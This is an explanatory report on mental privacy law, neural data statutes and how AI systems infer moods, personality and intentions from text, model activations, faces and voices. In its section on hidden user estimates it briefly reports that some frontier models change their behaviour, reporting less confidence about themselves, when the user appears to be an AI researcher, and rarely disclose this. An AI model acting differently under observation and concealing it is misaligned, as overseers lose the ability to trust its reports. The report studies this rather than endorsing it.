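# Mental privacy law and AI that infers mental states from behaviour

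## What is mental privacy, and why did lawmakers begin with brain data?

Mental privacy is a person's control over who has access to their mental states, meaning what they believe, feel, want, intend or attend to. Since 2021, Chile and several US states have passed laws meant to protect it. Most of these laws do so by protecting neural data, which is information obtained by measuring nervous system activity.

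Because lawmakers began with brain data, a person's legal protection can depend on what kind of data a company uses to infer her mood. Suppose a woman wears a headband that records her brain signals, and its app displays the label "low mood". In California, the recording falls into a special legal category, neural data. Suppose she also writes to a chatbot every evening, and the company behind it runs her messages through software that outputs the same label. Neither the messages nor that label counts as neural data, because California's definition excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". Other rules may still protect her. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) calls the protection of neural data necessary but far from sufficient, because so much else that companies collect reveals mental activity.

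### Mental states, and two senses of mental privacy

People who write about these laws use "mental state" in its everyday sense. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* lists perceptions, emotions, states of awareness or attention, desires, memories and thoughts, and deliberately leaves aside the philosophical dispute over what a mental state is. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, sort mental states into three kinds. Cognitive states concern knowledge, understanding and thinking, as when a man expects a recession or suspects that his doctor is wrong. Affective states are emotions and feelings, like the low mood in the example above. Conative states concern desire and will, as when the man wants to leave his job and intends to resign on Friday. These kinds can overlap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* puts hoping among the desires,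 though most people would also call hope a feeling.

"Mental privacy" has a narrow meaning and a wide one. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposed a right to mental privacy that would protect brain information recorded by a device. *Mental privacy*, by Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, defines it as the protection of a person's mental activity, which on its face requires no device. Ienca has since proposed the word "neuroprivacy" for the protection of neural data, and keeps "mental privacy" for the protection of information about the mind, however anyone obtained it. On the wide definition, the woman's chatbot raises a question of mental privacy as clearly as her headband does.

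### How a signal becomes a claim about a mind

Some statutes protect data from only one part of the nervous system. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, which handle thought, emotion and the coordination of movement. The peripheral nervous system is the network of nerves that connects them to the rest of the body, carrying instructions to muscles and organs and sensory signals back. People deliberately control some of these signals but have little control over others, such as those that regulate heart rate and digestion.

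*The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, explains why neural data is hard to define in law. Typing requires signals to travel from the brain through the peripheral nerves to the fingers, so a definition that covered all peripheral nervous system activity could turn keystrokes, mouse movements and smartwatch readings into neural data. Connecticut's legislature covered only the central nervous system. This avoids that result but leaves out breathing, heart rate and pupil size, which also respond to stress and arousal.

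Electroencephalography (EEG) is the most common way to measure brain activity from outside the head. Each neuron that fires gives off a tiny electrical discharge. When many fire at once, electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined voltage, which fluctuates from moment to moment. Manufacturers can fit these electrodes into headbands, earbuds and hard hats. Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, explains in *The Battle for Your Brain* that the signal is messy because nods, muscle twitches and blinks register on the same sensors (Grimm and Farahany, 2024).

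Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers show a person the same kind of stimulus many times and average the recordings. Unrelated activity tends to cancel out, leaving the response to the stimulus, which can indicate whether the person finds something familiar. In an interview for The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, Farahany described an experiment in which researchers slipped prompts into a video game, too briefly for players to notice, and used the players' brain responses to work out their PINs. Magee and colleagues more cautiously refer to "proxies" for the PINs.

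Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to detect the electrical activity that muscles produce when they contract. Motor nerves trigger these contractions when the brain orders a movement, and *Privacy and the Connected Mind* (Greenberg, Ringrose and colleagues, 2021) describes EMG as an indirect recording of the motor neurons. In *Decoding hand and wrist movement intention from chronic stroke survivors with hemiparesis* (2024), Meyers, Gabrieli and colleagues built a forearm sleeve with 150 electrodes to infer which movement a person with one-sided weakness is trying to make.

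Consumer versions have followed. *Advances in electromyography armbands for gesture recognition and multimodal fusion* reports that Meta's Orion armband combines muscle signals with motion sensing to recognise pinches, clenched fists, thumb taps and slides. Farahany told The Record that Mark Zuckerberg had typed at perhaps 45 to 50 words a minute with Meta's neural band. Companies and researchers accurately describe all this as reading intentions, but detecting an intention to pinch is far from detecting an intention to leave a job.

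Neither kind of sensor measures a mood or a plan. Greenberg and colleagues divide the working of a brain-computer interface, a system that turns brain recordings into some output, into four stages, and the headband can serve as the example:

1. Sensors measure the signal, and the device amplifies it, filters it and converts it to digital form.
2. Software separates the useful features of the signal from blinks and other interference.
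3. An algorithm translates those features into something usable, such as a score, a command or the label "low mood".
4. The device shows the result on a screen, or uses it to move a cursor or a robotic arm.

The claim about the mind first appears at stage three. Magee and colleagues compare raw EEG, heart rate and eye-tracking data to ink on paper, which means nothing until someone interprets the marks. To interpret such data, developers typically record people whose mental state they already know, because they gave them a task or asked them, and then fit a model that links patterns in the signal to those states.

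Ienca and Andorno describe an early experiment in which participants privately chose whether to add or subtract two numbers and held the choice in mind for a few seconds. From their brain activity, scientists could tell which operation they intended with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The result is evidence that intentions leave a detectable trace, but the scientists were only guessing between two known options. Ienca and Andorno concede that brain imaging does not read thoughts. It shows differences in activation between tasks, from which someone infers a thought.

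Models have since become much better at this, partly by using language models to fill in missing words. If a decoder recovers "close the" from a brain signal, a language model can supply "door" or "window" because it has learned which words tend to follow. Some of a decoded sentence therefore comes from the statistics of text rather than the person's brain signal. In 2024 Farahany judged consumer EEG very good at detecting fatigue, relaxation and basic emotional states but weaker at decoding words and images, and expected the gap to close quickly. Columbia University's *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* reports that several recent studies, including one by Meta, have shown effective language decoding with EEG caps.

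The headband and the chatbot in the opening example thus have more in common than their legal treatment suggests. In both cases a model infers the label, from voltages for the headband and from sentences for the chatbot. A statute that defines neural data by how it was measured separates the two because of that difference in input.

### How the idea reached legislatures

Concern about how the law protects the mind began before brain-sensing headbands were sold to consumers, and it focused at first on the state. The Center for Cognitive Liberty & Ethics opened in 1999. In the early 2000s, the writers Boire and Sententia developed the idea of cognitive liberty. According to *On Neurorights*, Sententia defined it as "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". She argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech,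 bars the government from forcibly manipulating a citizen's mental states.

Farahany approached cognitive liberty through criminal procedure in two law review articles in 2012. She asked whether the constitutional limits on searches and forced self-incrimination would protect a defendant from brain-reading evidence, and concluded that they probably would not. Under her version of cognitive liberty, people may learn about and change their own brains, and others may not learn about or change them without consent. The right includes mental privacy, which can yield to strong public interests, and freedom of thought, which cannot yield but covers much less.

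Two publications in 2017 turned these ideas into a programme. In April Ienca and Andorno proposed four human rights: to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They argued that a competent adult can usually decide whether to reveal ordinary personal information, such as a phone number, but a device may record brain signals without the person's awareness, and some of what the signals reveal is below conscious control. They also argued that privacy law protects information once it exists outside a person, whereas brain information is hard to separate from the neural activity that produces it, so the law should protect that activity too. They did not want an absolute right, and thought a court might sometimes order a brain scan of a suspect in a serious crime, though they saw that the ban on forced self-incrimination complicates this. The bioethicist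 Paul Root Wolpe, whom they quote, wanted a stricter rule under which the skull would be "a domain of absolute privacy".

*Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste, Goering and Agüera y Arcas, 2017), published in November, called for "neurorights" in international treaties. It proposed that neural data be shared only with a person's express consent and that its sale be strictly limited, perhaps like the US ban on selling organs. Rafael Yuste, a biologist at Columbia University, and his co-authors belonged to the Morningside Group, some 25 neuroscientists, ethicists, engineers and others who had met at Columbia that May. The Neurorights Foundation, which grew out of an initiative Columbia started in 2019, took the campaign for neurorights to governments.

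The campaign worked quickly. With lobbying support from the Foundation, Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the data drawn from it. According to JMIR's *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, the Foundation examined seven human rights treaties and found their protection of brain data insufficient. It also reviewed the policies of thirty consumer neurotechnology companies and found that all of them kept broad rights over their users' neural data. By mid-2025, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut had laws covering neural data.

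Lawmakers began with brain data, rather than inferences in general, largely because of who was asking for protection. Yuste's group was worried about devices that its members knew from the laboratory and expected to see in shops. Headbands sold to consumers also fall into a legal gap, because HIPAA, the main US medical privacy statute, may not cover data that people generate outside healthcare. A sensor is also something definite that drafters can refer to in a law. Magee and colleagues particularly blame legislators for taking definitions from medicine and science, where the purpose is diagnosis or precise research, and using them to protect people's inner lives.

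The founders of the movement also recognised that behavioural data can be revealing. Yuste and colleagues noted that typing patterns could help to diagnose Parkinson's disease early, and that the movements of people carrying smartphones could reveal early signs of Alzheimer's. They also warned that neural data from willing sharers, combined with searches and fitness records, would allow "good enough" conclusions about people who had shared nothing. Their remedy was to regulate neural data more strictly, which leaves the rules for searches and fitness records unchanged.

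Farahany and Ienca have since argued for a wider category, cognitive biometric data, which covers neural data and other bodily data, such as heart rate and eye movements, from which someone could infer mental states. Farahany also chairs a study committee on mental privacy for the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for US states. Even the wider category is limited to bodily data, so the woman's typed messages would probably remain outside it.

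### The tools of privacy law

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive handling of neural data, but only case by case. The early state laws therefore amended existing privacy statutes, and the protections they give people depend on the tools already in those statutes.

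The most important legal category here is sensitive data, meaning personal data to which a law gives extra protection. Typical lists include health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and genetic data. Adding neural data to such a list requires only a short amendment but has large effects, because a set of duties applies to everything on the list.

Those duties often include getting consent. Under an opt-out rule, the headband company may use the woman's data until she objects, while an opt-in rule requires it to get her agreement first. The difference matters because most people never change a default setting. (When Yuste and colleagues write that opting out should be the default for neural data, they mean an opt-in rule.) Magee and colleagues cite a survey of 23 jurisdictions, 17 of which require companies both to inform people and to get opt-in consent before processing sensitive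 data. California relies more on opt-out rules. Californians can limit a company's use of their neural data and opt out of its sale or sharing, according to *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), testimony to Vermont's legislature.

Privacy statutes in 22 of the 23 jurisdictions in the same survey also let people see the data a company holds about them, correct it and, in some circumstances, have it deleted. Magee and colleagues observe that these rights matter more for inferences than for raw recordings. The woman cannot sensibly correct a voltage, but she can dispute the label "low mood" if the law counts it as her data and she knows it exists.

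The last issue is enforcement. A private right of action lets an affected person sue a company for breaking the statute, without waiting for a regulator. If a privacy statute doesn't grant that right, the woman can complain to the state attorney general or another regulator, who then decides whether to enforce her rights under that statute.

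## What can a language model work out about a person's mind from text?

A language model can often estimate lasting facts about a writer, such as age or city, and can do so cheaply. Its estimates of moods, beliefs and intentions are less reliable and depend heavily on what the person was writing about. The woman with the chatbot is an easy case because she writes to it every evening. It could infer that she is depressed without her using the word, for example if she mentions that she was awake at four again and has cancelled dinner with her sister.

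### Why predicting words involves estimating the writer

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word from the words so far. People who differ in age, mood or purpose also differ in their wording, so a model predicts better if its calculations reflect who is likely to be writing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a web forum, where continuing a discussion requires a model to simulate the participants, including their goals and personality traits.

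Probability theory makes the same point. The chance that a particular word comes next is a weighted average over the kinds of people who might be writing:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(kind of writer | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, kind of writer)

The first factor on the right is an estimate of the writer. Nobody programs this estimate into the model, and the model need not represent it in this form, but training favours calculations that approximate it.

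Suppose, as an invented example, that one in ten of a chatbot's users is depressed, and that depressed users are four times as likely as the others to mention being awake at four in the morning. Of the users who mention it, 4 in 13, or about 31%, would be depressed. The remark roughly triples the estimated chance that a user is depressed, but most people who make it are not depressed, because the estimate depends as much on how common depression is among users as on what they write.

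A company can get such an estimate by asking the model a question about the user. It can also train the model further on users for whom the company already knows the answer, so that the model outputs a score instead of text.

### Lasting attributes

Companies drew conclusions like these from behaviour long before chatbots. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, Solove (2026) retells the best-known case, from a 2012 *New York Times* story. The US retailer Target used an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins.

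Solove cites findings that Facebook likes reveal a person's race with 95% accuracy, political party with 85% and drug use with 65%. These figures come from a 2013 study of about 58,000 volunteers by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, and they are values of a measure called AUC rather than rates of correct answers. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has a trait than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing would score 50%, so 65% for drug use is a modest result.

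Language models made this kind of profiling possible from ordinary prose, without a separate model for each trait. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models the posts of real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and the right answer was among its first three guesses up to 95% of the time. People could do the same work, but it cost about 100 times as much and took about 240 times as long. Removing identifying details from the text did little to prevent the inferences. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), researchers used GPT-4 to profile Reddit users automatically, then entered the attributes of the ten most identifiable users into LinkedIn's search filters to narrow down who they were.

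Location and income suit this method because they change slowly, so small hints from hundreds of posts add up, whereas a mood may colour only one message. Researchers can also check inferences about them against a correct answer. For a mood, the best check is usually the person's own report, which may be careless or incomplete. Solove mentions an overview of 327 inference studies, and nearly all the attributes he lists from it, such as age, occupation, religion and social class, are long-lasting.

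### Personality and depression

Personality is more stable than a passing state but less so than a fixed fact. Researchers usually compare a model's estimates with people's answers to a questionnaire on five broad traits, and report the correlation, r. Squaring r gives the share of the differences between people's scores that the estimates account for, so an r of 0.3 accounts for 9%. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarises earlier results of about 0.25 to 0.40 for written text, including 0.29 to 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reading Facebook posts.

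Ordinary chatbot use reveals less about personality than conversations designed to draw it out. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, built one GPT-4 chatbot to draw out personality and another to behave like ChatGPT's helpful assistant. The first inferred personality better than earlier methods that used existing text. The second achieved a mean correlation (r) of only 0.117, which explains little more than 1% of the differences in personality between people. Participants found conversations that focused directly on their personality just as natural and pleasant, so a company that wanted the information could steer towards it without annoying its users. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, later tested three newer models on 555 recorded interviews about people's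 recent emotional and social experiences and still found clear limits.

Two studies from 2026 estimated depression from chats and reached very different results. Both used versions of the PHQ, a standard questionnaire about symptoms over the previous two weeks. A total of 10 or more is the usual cutoff for moderate depression, though it is not a diagnosis.

*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) had more favourable material, conversations with the mental health support chatbot Ash. The researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and studied 3,953 users who had completed the questionnaire before their first conversation. They adapted an open language model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to read a user's first week of conversation and output a score from 0 to 27. On 422 users kept out of training, the model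 was off by four points on average, its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire, and the AUC at the cutoff was 0.88.

Those are strong results, but an unusually high proportion of these users, about four in five, were above the cutoff. A program that labelled everyone depressed would have been right about 80% of the time. When the model put a user above the cutoff, it was right 91% of the time. But its training had biased it towards predicting depression, so it wrongly flagged about a third of the users below the cutoff and placed only one of the 29 people with minimal symptoms in the correct band.

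Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected the everyday ChatGPT histories of 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, a quarter of whom were above the depression cutoff. As a group, these people wrote "I" and "me" more often than the rest, had more conversations about mental health (5.7% of their chats against 3.1%), and used ChatGPT more between 11pm and 5am. Identifying individuals was much harder. The best model had an AUC of 0.591 and missed just over half of the people above the cutoff. Of those it flagged, 34% were above the cutoff, compared with 25% if it had flagged people at random. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that this performance was far too weak for screening.

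Part of the gap comes from method. Sehgal and colleagues counted words in categories such as pronouns and anxiety terms and fed the counts into a simple statistical model, so a modern language model could probably do at least as well with the same histories. The material also matters, since people come to Ash to talk about how they feel, while most ChatGPT conversations are about something else. Earlier studies that Tieleman and colleagues review fit this explanation, with correlations of only 0.29 to 0.39 for Facebook posts and text messages. The correlation for one Facebook model, trained on White users, fell from 0.39 to 0.13 when its developers tested it on Black users. The evidence suggests that software can usefully estimate depression when people write at length about their moods, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so from conversations about recipes or homework.

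The questionnaire is not a perfect measure either. Tieleman and colleagues used another language model to compare transcripts with scores and found direct contradictions in 10% of cases. Some people may have rushed through the questionnaire, and some may have told the chatbot things they would not write on a form. A privacy law that lets people correct inferences will face the same problem, because there may be no record that shows which account is true.

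### Emotions, beliefs and intentions

The best check on emotion recognition is to ask the person who wrote the text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, did this with 123 American social media users, who submitted 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions each one expressed. Six other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Li and colleagues scored these labels by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a labeller's answers that are right with the share of the author's emotions that the labeller finds.

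The models scored 0.40, compared with 0.32 for people who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for people who differed from the author. The models beat the human readers, but the human scores were also low. The models found about half of the emotions that authors had marked, and roughly six in ten of the emotions they named were ones the author had not chosen. For grief, sadness and curiosity, readers from the author's own group did at least as well as the models. These were 2024 models, and current ones may score higher, but some of the shortfall arises because posts leave out what their authors feel, as when a grieving person posts a cheerful holiday photograph.

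Many tests also make the task too easy. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) warns that the texts in earlier studies of emotion inside language models contained emotion words. A model can recognise anger in "I am furious" from the word "furious" alone, which shows little about whether it could detect the low mood of a woman who writes only about sleep and a cancelled dinner.

There is less research on intentions, and most of it concerns what users want from a chatbot. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, a study of why chatbots flatter people, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompted models to rate users on nine scales, such as how far they were seeking information, emotional support or validation. Three people rated 90 of the same messages. For the largest models, agreement with these raters had an AUC of about 0.72, which is well above chance but well short of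 reliable. The raters had not written the messages, so the AUC measures the models' agreement with other outsiders rather than with the users themselves.

Cheng and colleagues then found a consistent error in the models' ratings. They showed two groups of people statements whose wording implicitly asked for reassurance. One group treated each statement as something a person says to another person, and expected that the speaker wanted comfort or reassurance 94% of the time. The other group imagined saying the same thing to an AI system, and expected that kind of support only 58% of the time. The models' ratings followed the first group's pattern. The models' training text consists largely of people talking to each other, and a person can intend something different by the same sentence when typing it to a machine.

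None of these experiments tested whether a model can infer the mental states people might most want to keep private, such as a man's suspicion that his doctor is wrong or his plan to resign on Friday, when he has mentioned neither. A model can guess at these, but there is little evidence on how often it would be right.

### Estimates that never appear in the text

The inferences described so far are outputs, such as scores or labels. A model may also estimate something about its user without writing it down. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the user from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, they take this as a sign that the activations contain that information.

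Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined some 2024 probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, a chatbot model from Meta. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate. A classifier that Garg trained on short sequences of the text, without the activations, was 92% to 98% accurate. The test conversations were role-plays that made each attribute obvious, so the probes' success neither establishes nor rules out that the model has an internal picture of the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, had already reported such "user models" in several open chatbots.

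Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied three language models using about 27,000 real conversations and some 31,000 adversarial prompts, which are messages meant to trick a model into misbehaving. Each model read a conversation and answered multiple-choice questions about the user on 13 attributes. One question offered six emotional states: neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer. They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first. The 128 numbers then contained most of the information that the first copy's answers about the user depended on.

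Holmov and colleagues could read the estimates reasonably well with this method, with F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.68. Probes that they trained on artificial introductions, in which the user more or less announced an attribute, scored almost perfectly on similar examples but only 0.39 to 0.43 on this mixed collection. Studies that rely on staged cues may therefore reveal little about ordinary use.

The estimates also affect the model's replies. In one model, changing the 128 numbers altered its answers about the user 78% of the time, against 13% for random changes of the same size. In one example, lowering the user's estimated income moved the model's travel suggestions towards cheaper options. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues strengthened the direction in the activations that corresponded to "this user wants emotional support", the replies offered more validation.

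Holmov and colleagues measured what a model estimates about its user but did not check whether the estimates were correct. Averaged over all their conversations, the estimated user was a middle-income, emotionally neutral, apolitical European man. Their method also starts with a question, so a model may produce an estimate only because someone asked for one.

Anthropic researchers found a language model that appeared to infer a user's first language without being asked. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description, so the descriptions had to carry real information. They applied this method to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian.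 Well before any Russian appeared, the descriptions referred to the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. This inference was unfounded, and the researchers traced the behaviour to faulty training data. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, but the researchers confirmed this case by other means.

Such estimates can last through a reply. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that probes could still detect the emotion of a user's message after the model had generated hundreds of further words and word fragments. A model may also be unable to report its estimate when asked. One forum experiment, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, found that a small Llama model's activations encoded the user's age, though the model was poor at stating it. Larger models can also use estimates without disclosing them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues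 found in *user awareness in frontier models* that some leading models behave differently when the user appears to be a particular AI researcher, for instance by reporting less confidence about their own behaviour. Holmov and colleagues note that the models rarely mention it.

This complicates the right to correct an inference. The woman could dispute the label "low mood" if a company had stored it. But if the estimate exists only in the model's activations while the chatbot writes its reply, there may be no label to show her, even though the estimate changed how the chatbot treated her, for example by making the reply gentler.

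### What companies do with the inferences

ChatGPT's memory feature keeps notes about users from one conversation to the next, including some conclusions about their states of mind. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives the example of an entry stating that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". It calls such entries psychological memories, and argues that legal lists of sensitive data do not capture them well. Many are closer to summaries than to inferences because they come from what users disclose, but inferring more takes little work. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), researchers used OpenAI's ordinary developer interface to process up to 100 of each participant's recent ChatGPT conversations, with no more than four of the user's messages from each. The categories they asked for included health, values, personality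 and goals.

Advertising gives companies a reason to infer people's mental states from text at scale. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations on topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show ads. Because this exclusion is based on topic, it may not cover a low mood that shows in a conversation not obviously about health, such as one about cancelled plans.

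OpenAI followed in January 2026, announcing that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and to keep ads away from subjects such as mental health and politics. Keeping conversations from advertisers protects users, but it does not stop OpenAI from drawing its own inferences. OpenAI matches the ads to users, so advertisers never need to see the conversations.

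OpenAI also infers age. In January 2026 it described a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals that include how old the account is, when the person uses it and the age they have given. Adults wrongly treated as minors can confirm their age with a selfie. This kind of appeal works for age because they notice the restrictions and can prove the error, whereas someone whose mood is misjudged can do neither.

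Detecting distress has the strongest justification, but it is statistically difficult. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also introduced an option to alert parents when a teenager appears to be in acute distress, and some laws now require chatbot operators to act on signs of suicidal thinking. Because users who show these signs are a tiny fraction of the total, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would, among a million users, correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag almost 10,000. A gentle message with a helpline number would do those 10,000 people little harm, but calling their parents or the police might harm them.

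Slingshot AI's researchers propose a depression estimate that updates whenever a person talks to the chatbot, with no questionnaire. Tieleman and colleagues argue that this would help those whom questionnaires miss, since people who are more depressed tend to drop out of studies earlier. This is a serious medical argument, but some people stop answering because they would rather not tell the company how they feel, and an estimate drawn from their conversations would cover them as well as those too unwell to continue.

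## How well can AI read emotions from faces and voices?

Software can measure facial movements and the sound of a voice quite well. It is much worse at inferring what a person feels from a frown or a flat voice, because people who feel the same thing often look and sound different. Suppose the woman who writes to her chatbot every evening switches to video calls. The company now has her face and voice as well as her words, but whether they improve its guess about her mood depends on how the software turns them into an emotion label.

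### From a recording to a label

Software that analyses faces and voices works in much the same stages as the software behind a brain-sensing headband. After a camera and microphone record the woman, the software finds and crops her face and separates her voice from background noise.

It then extracts features, which for voices are measurements such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. For faces, many researchers use the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible movements such as raising the inner eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the lips. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, for example, researchers ran one frame per second of each video through a neural network with 36 outputs. Of these, 31 corresponded to such movements and the other five to actions such as putting a hand over the face. They then averaged each output over the whole video,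 so a one-second frown in a 30-second clip would have little effect on the result.

A model trained on labelled examples, as with EEG, then links these features to an emotion. Many newer systems skip the separate measurements and learn directly from pixels and sound. Multimodal models, which handle text, images and audio together, can take the clip and a question about how the person feels.

The system outputs a label, often with a score, such as "sad, 0.7". The score reflects how closely the recording resembles training examples labelled sad. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the person recorded is sad only if someone has checked such scores against people whose feelings they knew by other means.

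Poor lighting, an odd camera angle or an unfamiliar accent can cause errors in the early steps, which better engineering can reduce. Bad labels are a deeper problem, because a model that learns them perfectly will still be wrong.

### What the labels record

To label the emotion in a recording, developers can ask the person recorded what she felt, ask other people to watch and judge, or assume the feeling from the situation. Asking viewers is very common because it is cheap and works for any video. For MELD, a widely used data set of about 13,000 lines from the television comedy *Friends*, viewers chose the emotion for each line. The labels record what viewers thought a character was feeling, which may not be what the actor felt.

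Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that research on faces has conflated three questions: how people's faces move when they feel something, how accurately others can tell what they feel, and how others react to a face regardless of what the person feels. Experiments with posed faces suit the third question, but researchers have often used them to answer the second.

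Researchers can also go wrong by assuming what someone feels from the situation they are in. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1983 experiment in which researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away, and read the babies' scowls as anger. The babies might equally have been confused or generally upset, and one of the original researchers later concluded that such movements showed distress rather than anger in particular.

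A developer's claim of "90% accuracy" may therefore mean only that the software agrees with viewers nine times out of ten. Li and colleagues' experiment with social media posts showed that such judgements can differ greatly from the person's own account. Viewers' opinions are still the right standard for some purposes. A company that wants to know whether customers will hear an employee as friendly should ask listeners, but it should not treat their answers as a report on her state of mind.

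### How often the face matches the feeling

For decades many psychologists held that each of a few basic emotions has its own facial expression, so that a scowl signals anger and a smile signals happiness. Companies built products on this idea. Microsoft, for instance, sold a service that it said could detect emotions such as anger, contempt and fear from video, and it described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated". In 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the feature.

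Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and four colleagues with different specialties reviewed the published evidence on whether facial expressions reveal emotions. For software, it matters how often people make the expected face when they have the emotion, and how often they make it when they don't.

On the first question, Barrett and colleagues relied mainly on a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, most of them in laboratories where researchers tried to provoke an emotion. The expected face appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, and in 15% to 25% depending on the emotion, so someone who waited for it would miss about four episodes in five. The link between face and emotion is better than chance, and real for most emotions, but the correlation between the intensity of the face and the measure of emotion averaged 0.32, which means one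 accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

It is unclear how reliably a facial expression indicates an emotion, because most studies did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion. The results of individual studies are not encouraging. Some psychologists regard a smile that also wrinkles the corners of the eyes as a sign of genuine happiness. In one field study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters smiled that way, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time. In another, 25 of 119 did. Contact with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winners said they were.

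Press reports differ on how often people scowl when they are angry. Barrett told Medical Xpress (2018) that they do so about 20% of the time, and gave a figure of about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. A more recent article, Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*, quotes about a third for Americans. By all three estimates, angry people usually don't scowl, and people also scowl when they are concentrating.

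Posed expressions match the textbook expression for each emotion more closely than spontaneous ones do. This helps to explain why the idea of standard expressions lasted and why software trained on posed faces can look impressive in tests. However, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that, of 13 emotions, they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Viewers also changed their judgements when they read the scenario alongside the photograph.

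The best evidence on the other side comes from larger studies that dropped the short list of basic emotions. The 2024 study that used the 36-output network examined 45,231 recordings of people reacting to videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and collected the participants' own accounts of their feelings. Their faces carried information about at least 12 dimensions of emotional experience. People's own accounts are the right kind of label for this question, and the finding suggests that the older studies looked for too few patterns. However, the participants' accounts varied along 21 dimensions, and a link found across tens of thousands of recordings can still be too weak to determine what one person is feeling. Alan Cowen, one of the researchers, founded Hume AI, which sells emotion recognition.

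Barrett and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on the person and the context, so software that takes in more than the face might still be able to infer emotions.

### Multimodal models and differences between groups

Multimodal models can use what a person says, how they say it and what is happening around them, which gives them some of the context that earlier systems lacked, but in 2025 they were still unreliable. MME-Emotion tested 20 of these models on eight kinds of task using more than 6,000 video clips, and the best achieved a recognition score of 39.3%. General models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on broad ability, while some specialised models did comparably well after extra training on emotion. People did substantially better than the models on EmoBench-M, another 2025 test, whereas Li and colleagues had found that models outperformed human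 readers on text.

Models have improved greatly since then, and current ones probably score higher. On tests where viewers supplied the correct answers, though, a high score shows only that the model agrees with viewers.

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In 2018 Lauren Rhue, then at Wake Forest University, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they were smiling to the same degree. Microsoft's system rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Both systems have since changed or disappeared, but a model trained on viewers' labels can learn their prejudices in the same way.

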